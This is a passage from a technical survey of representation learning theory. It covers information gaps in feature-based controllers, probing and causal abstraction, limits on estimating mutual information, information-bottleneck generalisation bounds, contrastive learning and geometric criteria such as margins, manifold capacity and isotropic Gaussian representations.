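These are the information gap, the accessibility gap and the fitting gap. An information gap of zero is equivalent to Bayes sufficiency for the chosen loss. In the two-bit example under log loss, the information gap is 0 and the accessibility gap for logistic regression is 1 bit. More training data may reduce the fitting gap, and a richer family of rules reduces the accessibility gap, but only changing what the controller sees can reduce the information gap.

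If the controller's input has finitely many possible values, we can calculate R_Z exactly. States with the same input must receive the same choice, so we group them, average the loss of each strategy within each group and pick the strategy with the lowest average. Li and Shen give an example from the SmolLM2 responses that two people rated. Two requests fell under the same policy and had the same two features switched off, so the controller could not tell them apart.

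| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the first request and refuse the second, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.05. Without that information, the best single choice is to refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125. The information gap for this pair is therefore 0.2625. Li and Shen chose the pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

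Checking pairs of states can miss a conflict. Suppose three states share one input. Asking and assisting are both ideal for state 1, asking and refusing for state 2, and refusing and assisting for state 3. In each state, the remaining strategy has a loss of 1. Any two states have an ideal strategy in common, but no strategy is ideal for all three. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because the expected losses in the three states are the probabilities of refusing, assisting and asking. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. Li and Shen prove that with m strategies, every minimal conflict (one that disappears if we remove any state) involves at most m states, so with three strategies, checking all pairs and triples is enough.

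### The audit of three language models

Li and Shen applied this analysis to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. The controller saw only the policy text and whether certain selected features were on or off. The two gaps given for SmolLM2 in the first section come from two autoencoders trained from different starting points. The table lists them with the other results. Each set of 96 states covers eight policy areas, and all losses range from 0 to 1.

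| Model and scoring | States | Features | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, human ratings, new policy areas | 96 | 2 | 0.1166 and 0.1082 |
| SmolLM2, human ratings, original sample | 80 | 2 | 0.0345 and 0.0353 |
| SmolLM2, automatic scores | Two sets of 96 | 2 | 0.0430 to 0.1015 |
| Phi, automatic scores | Two sets of 96 | 2 | 0.0331 to 0.0557 |
| Qwen2.5, automatic scores, layer 17 | 96 | 2 | 0.137 |
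| Qwen2.5, automatic scores, layer 19 | 96 | 16 | 0.039 |

The original sample of 80 includes policy areas that Li and Shen had used to select the features, which may partly explain its smaller gaps. The models can't be ranked from these rows because the responses and scoring methods differ.

For Qwen2.5, Li and Shen also measured the other two gaps, this time without showing the controller the policy. With 16 features from layer 19, the risk rose from 0.338 with full information to 0.466 for the fitted rule. This increase consisted of an information gap of 0.060, an accessibility gap of 0.047 and a fitting gap of 0.022. The accessibility gap is specific to rules that add up separate contributions from each feature. Allowing pairs of features to interact reduced it to 0.007, and allowing triples removed it. A better controller could therefore have recovered at most about half of the excess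 loss on these 96 states.

The number of features does not explain the gaps. Two on/off features can form four codes, and three are enough to identify the best of three strategies, so an ideal pair would have no information gap. With 32 features and the policy, the gap in the human ratings falls to zero, but this is weak evidence of adequacy because so many features can give nearly every state its own code. An unrestricted rule can then look up the best strategy for each recorded state and still be useless on a new one.

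Noise in the scores is a more serious limitation. Taking the minimum over noisy scores tends to select strategies that were scored too favourably, which can change the apparent gap. The human and automatic scores for the same responses had a rank correlation of only 0.379. The audit also cannot show whether the information was lost in the model's activations, the autoencoder, the choice of features or the reduction to on and off. The conflict among three states appeared only in a benchmark built to contain it. Li and Shen found a candidate in natural language, but new tests did not confirm it.

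### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a fitted rule, so any of the three gaps can make it fail, which is why Sevetlidis warns against reading a failure as missing information. A successful probe does prove something, because no probe can have a lower average log loss than H(Y|Z). Suppose Y is a yes/no fact with 1 bit of entropy, and a probe reaches a log loss of 0.2 bits on a large set of fresh examples. Then

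I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits,

apart from sampling error. If the log loss is 1 bit, the same inequality only gives I(Z;Y) ≥ 0, which we already knew. A linear probe on the two bits above would fail in this way, although they determine Y completely.

When a probe fails, a more powerful one may succeed by computing something that the network never did. For example, a probe that contains a table of birthdays can look up a birthday from a copied name, but we would learn little from its success about what the network had computed. Researchers have tried to correct for this by measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the debate over how powerful a probe should be was never resolved.

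Even a simple, accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable. To test that, researchers change the internal values and see whether the output changes as expected.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

The main framework for such tests is causal abstraction, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if interventions on both have matching effects. In one task that Sutter and colleagues used, the network completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using its one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse.

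To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers run it on two sentences. An invertible function called an alignment map converts the activations in one layer into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researchers copy the values of those coordinates from one run to the other, convert the result back into activations and run the remaining layers. The trial succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap. They train the alignment map to make as many trials as possible succeed.

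Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
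- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. The activations identify the input, so the coordinates after a swap can contain everything needed to compute the algorithm's answer. The inverse map can then send those coordinates to an activation that makes the network give that answer. In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to produce the output.

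The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. In Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on the sentence task even when the weights were random and the models had learned nothing. But linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task.

The non-linear map's accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The theorem only shows that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that limited data is enough to learn one that works on new inputs, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful check.

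Restricting alignment maps to linear functions avoids the theorem but may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. The risk seemed small when *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of such a variable having a causal role in a pretrained large language model, although there was one in small recurrent networks.

But linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose one direction in a language model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with positive values meaning plural. Add a neuron that is −1 after "man" and +1 after "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Now choose a coordinate at 45° between the neuron and the verb direction, and copy its value from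 a sentence about a woman to one about a man. If both sentences start at −0.5 in the verb direction, the copy adds half of the neuron's difference of 2 to that direction in the man's sentence. This moves it to +0.5, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test appears to show that gender controls the number of the verb, but the model never uses the neuron in normal operation.

The researchers found such features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A successful intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a network uses a variable, even when the map is linear.

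### How much information can a sample certify?

In practice, we have to estimate information from samples, and McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how much any method can guarantee. Consider a procedure that takes N samples of (X,Y) and returns a lower bound on I(X;Y). Suppose that the bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for N ≥ 50, with probability at least 96%, the bound is no higher than

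2 ln N + 5 nats.

The sample size therefore has to grow exponentially with the amount of information that we want to certify.

The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday paradox. Mutual information between discrete quantities cannot exceed the entropy of either, so any lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy of X. Suppose all N samples of X are different. They might come from a distribution with an enormous number of possible values, or from one with only about 148N² equally likely values. N draws from the smaller distribution contain a repeat only about 0.3% of the time, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the sample. The smaller distribution has an entropy of ln(148N²), or about 2 ln N + 5, so a procedure that has to be correct in both cases cannot return a lower bound greater than this entropy.

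McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between pairs of related news articles at about 120 bits, using models trained on 68,348 pairs. For N = 68,348, the limit is

2 × 11.13 + 5 = 27.3 nats, or about 39 bits.

To certify 120 bits, which is 83 nats, N would have to be at least e^((83 − 5)/2), or about 10¹⁷ pairs.

Their estimate of 120 bits has no such guarantee. They trained one model to predict an article on its own and another to predict it from the related article, then subtracted the second log loss from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference may be too high or too low. The method can still be accurate, and on an artificial problem with a true value of 106.3 nats it gave 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0. When they shuffled the article pairs so that the true value should be close to zero, the method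 gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

The limit matters for a claim that a general-purpose representation has kept hundreds of bits about a document, but not for a yes/no target, which has at most 1 bit of entropy. A probe can certify most of that bit from a modest sample.

Usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of an estimate from N samples is at most

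4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R measures how easily V can fit random noise and the log probabilities stay between −B and B. With a million samples, B = 5 and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.03 nats. For many common choices of V, the first term also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This does not get around McAllester and Stratos's limit, because usable information is not always a lower bound on mutual information. A restricted reader may predict Y so badly without the input that the input appears to help more than it should.

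Proving that information is absent is even harder. A high entropy means that no predictor could reach a low log loss, but McAllester and Stratos observe that we can't rule out future models that predict far better than today's. Similarly, when every probe tried has failed to read a variable from a representation, the variable may still be there, as in the intercepted messages, in a form that nobody has yet learned to decode.

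## What compression proves about performance on new data

A network learns from a finite set of examples, and a representation that works on those examples may fail on others. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data from the same distribution minus the average loss on the training data. An old idea is that compression keeps this gap small, because a model that has discarded most of the detail in its examples can't have fitted their random quirks. Researchers have tried to prove this for two measures of compression. One is I(X;Z), the information that a representation Z keeps about its input X. The other is I(S;W), the information that the trained weights W contain about the whole training set S.

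### The information bottleneck and the dispute over it

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It looks for the representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the target Y is worth compared with a bit about the input X. If β is 1 or less, a constant representation is already optimal, because Z can't contain more information about Y than about X. As β grows, the optimum approaches a minimal sufficient representation.

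In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that deep networks solve this problem during training. They predicted a fitting phase, in which I(Z;Y) rises, followed by a compression phase, in which I(X;Z) falls and the network performs better on new inputs. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks trained on a simple yes/no task.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarizes the objections, which came quickly. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks that used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues then found compression with ReLU on tasks whose inputs contained irrelevant information. A later review of these experiments concluded that the results depend heavily on how one estimates mutual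 information.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues identified a more basic problem. If a deterministic network receives one of 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each input produces different activations, I(X;Z) is 10 bits in every layer throughout training. If the inputs are continuous and the activation function is one-to-one, as tanh is, I(X;Z) can be infinite. Neither value can fall during training. The estimates in the early experiments fell because researchers sorted activations into bins before measuring information. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its activations move towards −1 and 1 and end up in the same few bins, so the estimate falls even though the activations still identify the input.

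The binned estimate therefore detects clustering, which may well matter for generalisation. In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) cite experiments in which the generalisation error varied with this geometric kind of compression and not with I(X;Z). They also object that I(X;Z) can't favour representations with simple decision boundaries, because scrambling a representation invertibly leaves I(X;Z) unchanged.

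Recent papers still make the claim. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the standard quantities with ones based on synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs taken together, and reports compression phases where the original theory shows none. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) extends the claim to language models. It tracked the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 through training and found that its representations first gained information about the text to be predicted, then slowly lost information about the input. Smaller models compressed much less. Across six families of models, the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) correlated with scores on six benchmarks.

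To measure information at this scale, Conklin and colleagues scaled each activation vector to length 1 and assigned it softly to nearby points from a random set on the sphere. This is a smoother form of binning, so Goldfeld's objection still applies. A falling estimate means that the activations point in more similar directions, but the network may not have lost any information. Most of their results also concern information about single tokens (words or word fragments) instead of the whole context. The correlation between the ratio and benchmark scores could arise because better training improves both.

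Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression without using mutual information. In nine image networks, they tested how well a linear map could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of the networks, reconstruction was nearly perfect at the first layer that combines neighbouring positions, but recovered only 10% to 40% of the variance at the last such layer. The loss was mostly greater in layers that were narrower relative to their input, and trained layers didn't consistently lose more than layers with random weights. Much of the compression in these networks therefore seems to come from their design rather than from learning.

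### A small representation can still overfit

Even if networks do compress their inputs, we need a theorem to connect this to the gap. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that with probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples, the gap is at most

√[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample. In a simple counterexample, half of all inputs have the label 1, and an encoder contains a table of a million training examples. It outputs the recorded label for an input in the table and 0 for any other input. Z is a single bit, so with δ = 5% the gap should be at most 0.0017 under the conjecture. The training error is zero, but if new inputs are almost never in the table, the test error is about 50%.

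The conjecture goes wrong because it treats the encoder as fixed before anyone saw the data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that includes the missing cost. Leaving out smaller terms and logarithmic factors, it is of the order of

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n],

where φ is the encoder. The first term counts what Z contains about the input beyond the label, and the second counts what the encoder has absorbed from the training set. In the counterexample, the first term is tiny and the second enormous. The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap, but not the only way or a necessary one.

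This was the first rigorous bound of its kind, but Sefidgaran and colleagues call it "not convincing" because it has similar shortcomings to an earlier bound that is vacuous (it permits any error) in reasonable settings. They prove a different bound, which replaces I(X;Z) with the length of a joint description of the representations of the training and test inputs. By 2026, the theorem that survived the dispute needed a term for what the encoder had learned from S. The next question is whether that term would be enough by itself.

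### Information in the weights

Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky showed in 2017 that it is. For losses between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √[I(S;W) / 2n],

with I(S;W) in nats. The expectation is over the random training set and any randomness in training. The proof compares the real situation, in which W was trained on S, with an imaginary one in which W was trained on a different sample and is therefore independent of S. The KL divergence between the two is exactly I(S;W). TU Berlin's *PAC-Bayes and Mutual Information Bounds for Generalization* derives the result in three steps:

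1. For any function g and any distributions P and Q, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives E_P[g] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^g]. Take P as the real situation, Q as the imaginary one, and g as λ times the gap, for some λ > 0.
2. In the imaginary situation, the training loss is an average of n independent losses that W has never seen, so the expected gap is zero. Hoeffding's lemma then gives ln E_Q[e^g] ≤ λ²/8n.
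3. Together, these give λ · E[gap] ≤ I(S;W) + λ²/8n. Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(8n · I(S;W)), gives the bound. Repeating the argument with −g covers negative gaps.

If a model retains 10,000 nats (about 1.8 kilobytes) about a million examples, the expected gap is at most √(10,000/2,000,000) = 0.071. If it retains one nat per example, the bound is 0.71, which is useless for most purposes.

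The bound limits the gap between error on the training data and error on new data, but both errors can still be high. For example, a model that ignores its training data and answers at random has I(S;W) = 0 and a gap of zero. A model can't correctly answer questions about facts that follow from no rule, such as birthdays, without storing those facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this need for storage with the low dependence on the sample that keeps the gap small.

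For language models, nobody can compute I(S;W) directly, but it can't exceed the length of a description of the weights. In a model with 124 million 16-bit weights, that length is about 1.4 billion nats. If the model is trained on 8 million independent documents, the bound is about 9.3, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, we would have to compress the model to about 29 kilobytes.

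Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a related argument to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in 2023. They restricted training to a small set of directions in the space of weights, which made the models highly compressible. In 2024, they counted tokens instead of documents as data points and extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The performance these bounds guarantee is far worse than measured performance, and the bounds concern how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

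Researchers can also estimate a description length from the training process. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, divided a training set into 40 blocks, trained a model on the first few, recorded its log loss on the next block's labels, and continued until they had used all the data. They added up these losses and subtracted the final model's loss on the same labels. The difference, the prequential regret, is roughly the number of bits spent on learning the model. Its correlation with the gap in error rate was 0.92 across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The correlation was 0.08 for estimates of I(S;W) and 0.72 for the combined quantity from Kawaguchi and colleagues.

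The correlation is better evidence than the accompanying guarantee. The theorem for deterministic training concerns a pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set. It rules out a given number of test errors only if the probability of a random split producing that number is below some threshold. But the threshold is lower than the probability of any single split, so the theorem cannot rule out any outcome that could occur. The bound therefore allows every test answer to be wrong, however small the regret.

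### What a model stores and what it expresses

The low correlation for I(S;W) may come from poor estimates, but the Xu–Raginsky bound fails to guarantee the performance of some successful learners even when we know I(S;W) exactly. Modern networks often interpolate, which means they fit every training label, including wrong ones. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every interpolating model stores exactly n · H(Y|X) bits about the noise in its training labels. Running the model on the training inputs recovers all n labels, so the model must contain all the label information that the inputs lack. The Xu–Raginsky bound is then at least √(H(Y|X)/2), with the entropy in nats, however many examples there are.

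Nikolaou's example has 4,096 training points, each with one informative feature and 16 irrelevant bits. The label has a 20% chance of being wrong for half of the inputs and a 10% chance for the others, so even the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15%. H(Y|X) is 0.595 bits, or 0.412 nats, and every interpolating model stores about 2,437 bits of noise. The bound can't go below 0.45 for any of them, but they perform very differently:

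| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the 15% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The first learner, built for the example, returns the recorded label if an input was in the training set. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training points with the same value of the informative feature, so a single wrong label has little effect.

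Expressed information measures this difference. For a new input x, the expressed information V(x) is the entropy of a learner's predictions when it is retrained many times on fresh samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction, and large if the prediction depends on which noisy labels are in the sample.

For two classes, Nikolaou derives the excess error exactly from V(x) and whether the most common prediction is the right one. For example, with very many examples, the nearest-neighbour rule copies a fresh noisy label. For half of the inputs, that label is wrong 20% of the time, and each wrong copy raises the chance of an error from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the error on average. For the other half, the label is wrong 10% of the time and each wrong copy adds 0.8, for an average increase of 0.08. The excess error across all inputs is 0.10 in the limit, a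 little below the 0.125 measured with 4,096 points.

Conditional mutual information, a refinement of I(S;W), doesn't solve the problem. It measures how much a trained model reveals about which example in each of n pairs was randomly picked for training. Unlike I(S;W), it is always finite, but Nikolaou proves that for an interpolating model the resulting bound is never below the lowest possible error rate, whether the learner is good or bad. Besides label noise, the number of parameters can also be an obstacle. Roi Livni proved in 2023 that in stochastic convex optimisation, a well-understood class of learning problems, accurate learners must have an I(S;W) that grows with the number of parameters, even though the number of examples they need does not.

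Expressed information is useful in practice because we can estimate it without labels, by training two copies of a learner on separate halves of the data and comparing their predictions on new inputs. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the accuracy gap to the best choice of learner was 60% smaller when choosing the lowest V than when using ordinary validation on held-out labels. But V can't detect an error that every copy makes, such as repeating a birthday that every source misprints.

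### What pretraining can guarantee for later tasks

The bounds so far assume that training and testing use the same task, but companies usually pretrain a representation on one task and then use it for others. A common pretraining method is contrastive learning, in which a network learns which items belong together. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions, and SimCLR learns to match two altered versions of the same image.

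Kazusato Oko, Licong Lin, Yuhang Cai and Song Mei introduced approximate sufficiency to explain why this works. They proved that encoders that minimise CLIP's loss on the training sample are approximately sufficient. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) gives three equivalent definitions of approximate sufficiency and extends the theory to other contrastive losses, including SimCLR's.

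We can derive the core of the idea from the tools already introduced. Let X be an image, X′ its partner and Z the representation of X. The network has to pick X′ from a set of candidates. If the set is very large, the lowest loss achievable from Z exceeds the lowest loss achievable from X by

I(X;X′) − I(Z;X′) = I(X;X′|Z).

If a trained network's loss is within ε of the lowest loss achievable from X, then I(X;X′|Z) ≤ ε. Now take a later task with a target Y, and suppose that once we know the partner X′, the original X tells us nothing more about Y. The data-processing inequality then gives

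I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;X′|Z) ≤ ε.

Predicting Y from Z instead of X therefore raises the lowest achievable log loss by at most ε. For losses between 0 and 1, the increase is at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02 nats, this bound is 0.1, or 10 percentage points of error.

The condition on Y is strong. If SimCLR changes the colours of its images at random, the partner contains little information about the original colours. A representation can then be perfectly sufficient for pretraining but useless for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) assumes an idealised version of the condition, in which altering an input loses no information about the factors that generated it.

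The guarantee also depends on how far the loss is above its lowest possible value, which nobody knows for real images and captions. To prove that heads can learn later tasks easily, Oko and colleagues further assume that images and text come from a shared hierarchy of hidden variables.

### What a minimal representation throws away

A representation that keeps only what its training task requires can lack the information needed to detect unusual inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves an idealised version of this. In its setup, the input X consists of class features, which determine the label Y, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. The two are independent, and every training image comes from the same domain. If the representation Z is sufficient for Y and minimises the information bottleneck objective, then Z contains no information about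 the domain features, because keeping any would increase I(X;Z) without improving the prediction of Y.

A classifier of colon tissue, for example, can classify its training images without recording that they are microscope images, because all of them are. If it then receives a photograph of a house number, an ideally compressed representation won't show that the input is unfamiliar. The system therefore can't abstain on unfamiliar inputs that its representation has merged with familiar ones.

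The researchers measured the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on colon tissue, a detector based on the network's confidence wrongly flagged 53.0% of familiar images on average across eight sets of outside images, and a more elaborate detector, ReAct, flagged 61.2%. Adding a filter that compared images using DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images, cut ReAct's rate to 0.7%. DINOv2 alone was nearly perfect on outside images but wrongly flagged 67.4% of familiar images when the unfamiliar ones were other types of colon tissue, so the system needed both representations.

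The theorem's term for its result, "collapse", is too strong for the trained networks. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the domain information directly, and that a detector may fail to use information that is present. Their figures suggest that much of the domain information survived training and that the detector based on confidence failed to use it. In the same colon network, a detector that measured distances between internal activations had an error of only 12.5% on outside images. In a network trained on kidney tissue, its error was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% for the detector based on confidence.

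## What the shape of a representation shows

Scrambling a representation invertibly does not change its mutual information with any target, but it can change all the distances and angles between points. Simple heads depend on these. A nearest-neighbour head, for example, predicts a point's label from the labels of the points closest to it. Geometric criteria of adequacy describe arrangements of points that let such heads succeed.

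### Room between the classes

The oldest of these criteria is linear separability with a margin. Give two classes the labels y = 1 and y = −1. A representation separates them with margin γ if there is a unit vector u such that

y(u·z) ≥ γ

for every point z. Each class then lies on its own side of a flat boundary, and no point is closer to the boundary than γ.

In 1962, Albert Novikoff proved that a margin limits the mistakes of a very simple learner, the perceptron. It starts with the weights w = 0, guesses the sign of w·z for each point, and adds yz to w after a mistake. If no point is further than R from the origin, it makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many dimensions the representation has. The proof tracks the length of w over M mistakes:

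- Each mistake raises u·w by at least γ, so w ends up with a length of at least Mγ.
- Each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R², because a mistake means that w did not point towards yz. The length is therefore at most R√M.

Together, these give Mγ ≤ R√M, or M ≤ (R/γ)².

To get a guarantee about new data, we can run the perceptron once through n random examples and keep the weights from a step picked at random. The perceptron classifies each example before learning from it, so the expected error of the weights we keep is at most (R/γ)²/n. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this is 1%. The margin must hold for the whole population, and the encoder must not have been trained on the n examples. The encoder from the previous section that memorised a million examples has a large margin on those examples but still fails on about half of new inputs.

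A margin depends only on the points nearest the boundary, whereas manifold capacity depends on how all of the points are arranged. The "manifolds" here are the sets of points that belong to each class. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate the capacity for two classes as follows. Flip the sign of every point in one class, so that a boundary separates the classes if it has all the flipped and unflipped points on one side. Let V be the cone of all combinations of these points with non-negative weights, and let t be a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates. Then

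N* = E‖Π(t)‖² and α = 2/N*,

where Π(t) is the point of V closest to t, and α is the capacity. N* is roughly the number of dimensions that a random projection must keep for the classes to remain separable.

Suppose each class has shrunk to a single point and the two points are at right angles. V is then a quarter of a plane, N* is 1 and the capacity is 2. If the classes instead consist of 200 points, all at right angles to one another, N* is 100 and the capacity is 0.02. A linear head can separate the classes perfectly in both cases, so its accuracy on these points would be the same even though the capacities differ.

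Chun and colleagues measured capacity in the language model Ministral 3 8B as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions step by step. They grouped 256 expressions by whether a given sub-expression was true. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote down the value of that sub-expression, then fell back. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the value to evaluate a larger expression. Linear probes could still read the value long after the first peak, so low capacity is not evidence that the information is missing. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model separates only the values it is about to use. Measuring capacity doesn't require training a classifier, but a value computed from 256 points gives no bound on the error for a new expression.

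### Spreading the points out

In 2020, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed judging the representations that contrastive learning produces by two quantities, both of which should be low:

alignment = E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

uniformity = log E[exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)]

Here, x and x′ are two altered versions of one image, x and y are unrelated images, and every representation f(x) has length 1. Wang and Isola proved that the usual contrastive loss approaches the sum of two terms when the network has to pick the match from a very large number of candidates. Perfect alignment minimises one term, and an even spread over the sphere minimises the other.

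Alignment and an even spread do not guarantee that images of the same class lie close together. Suppose that altered versions of one photograph never resemble altered versions of another. A network could then send all versions of each photograph to a single random point on the sphere. It would have perfect alignment and an even spread, but two photographs of cats would be no closer together, on average, than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. A guarantee about classification therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the altered versions of different cat photographs overlap.

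Coding-rate reduction, which Yi Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020, can use labels to bring classes together. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook that Ma co-wrote, interpret the layers of deep networks as steps of an algorithm for compression of this kind. Let the columns of Z be n points in d dimensions. The number of bits needed to store each point with a mean squared error of ε² is about

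R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ).

The quantity to maximise is

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ),

where Zⱼ contains the nⱼ points of class j. It is large when the points as a whole fill many dimensions but each class fills few. Suppose two equally large classes in the plane consist of unit vectors and ε² = 0.1. If one class lies along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis, ΔR is 1.26 bits. If both lie along the horizontal axis, ΔR is zero.

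The theorem behind the method fixes the total size of each class's points and limits the number of dimensions each class may occupy. If the representation has room for all of these dimensions at once and ε is small enough, the best arrangement places the classes in subspaces at right angles to one another. The theorem applies only to the training points in Z, so it doesn't establish where new inputs will fall. A low ΔR also doesn't mean that the classes are hard to separate. If one class sits at +1 on the horizontal axis and the other at −1, a linear head separates them perfectly, but ΔR is zero because flipping a point's sign doesn't change ZZᵀ.

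### The case for a Gaussian

The most ambitious claim of this kind is that one distribution of representations is best for every later task. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that this is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Their method trains a network to give similar representations to different versions of an image, while a second term in the loss pushes the distribution of all representations towards this Gaussian.

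The argument for linear heads starts from two representations that contain the same features and have the same total variance. For example, two features might have variances of 1 and 1 in the first representation and 1.9 and 0.1 in the second. Heads are often trained with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks each weight by the fraction λ/(variance + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weights shrink by 9% for both features in the even representation. In the uneven one, they shrink by 50% for the weak feature and 5% for the strong one. The even representation is therefore better in the worst case, where the task depends on the weak feature, but the uneven one is better when the task depends on the strong feature.

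A second lemma states that, without a penalty, even variances minimise the random error in the head's weights. In the example, the total error variance is proportional to 1/1 + 1/1 = 2 for the even representation and 1/1.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 10.5 for the uneven one. The larger error in the weights doesn't make the predictions worse, however, because ordinary least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the representation.

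The Gaussian itself enters with nearest-neighbour heads, which average the labels within a small radius r. Part of their squared bias is proportional to r⁴ times the Fisher information,

J(p) = E‖∇ log p(z)‖²,

where p is the density of the representations. For a given total variance, only the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest possible J(p). The derivation assumes that the target changes equally steeply in all directions on average, so that no feature matters more than another. The theorem also leaves a remainder of the order of r⁴, the same order as the term that the Gaussian minimises, so the remainder need not be negligible.

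The theorem takes the information in the representation as given. If the network that scatters photographs at random drew its points from a Gaussian, it would meet the Gaussian target perfectly and still be useless for recognising cats.

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) object that natural tasks have structure, so the worst case is the wrong standard. They also found that LeJEPA's training term barely enforces its target. The term projects a batch of representations onto random directions and checks whether each projection looks Gaussian. They constructed batches of 256 points in 64 dimensions that occupied only 48 of them, and every batch passed the check. When the points occupied only 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches still passed. Larger batches helped, but checking more directions didn't.

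In trained LeJEPA networks, the representations were far from isotropic, and ambiguous images had shorter vectors than clear ones. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent, so this pattern can't occur. Das and Chaudhari trained networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with three versions of the second loss term:

| Second term in the loss | Accuracy of a linear head |
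|---|---|
| LeJEPA's original | 78.92% |
| Stricter test of all the Gaussian's properties | 79.98% |
| The same test without the independence of length and direction | 81.00% |

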